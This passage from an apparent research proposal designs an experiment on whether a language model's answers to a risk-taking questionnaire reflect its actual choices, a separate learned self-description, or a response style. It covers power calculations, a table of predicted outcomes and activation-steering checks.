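3. Count each training run as one row of data, however many answers it gives. With 17 runs per group, the experiment has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two groups. A difference of half a standard deviation takes about 64.

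Compared with the control group, the explanations predict the following:

| Training | A disposition causes the answers | A separate self-description does | A response style does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Choices and risk scores both change | Only choices change | Only choices change |
| Statements about itself | Risk scores change only if choices do | Only risk scores change | Neither changes |
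| High ratings of unrelated things | Neither changes | Neither changes | Agreement rises on all scales, with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items alike |

Real results will probably be a mixture, and the size of each change would show how much each explanation contributes.

Even if training on risky choices changes both the choices and the questionnaire scores, it may have taught the model two separate things. To check this, the researcher can look for the direction in the activations that distinguishes the risky copies from the control group while they make decisions, with no questionnaire in the prompt. Subtracting this direction should make the choices cautious again. If it doesn't, the direction only predicts risk-taking, like the risk vector in Yap's study, and the researcher needs to find another one.

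The researcher then subtracts the same direction while the model fills out the questionnaire. If the model's risk scores return to normal and its ratings of the described person stay the same, the state that causes its choices also causes its answers. If the risk scores stay high, the model has learned a self-description that no longer depends on what it does.

Even a clear success would show only that the questionnaire can detect risk-taking. Existing models' scores might still differ for other reasons. The researcher should therefore repeat the experiment on models from several developers and measure how much the score changes for a given change in choices. If two untrained models make equally risky choices but score a full point apart, the difference must come from something other than risk-taking.
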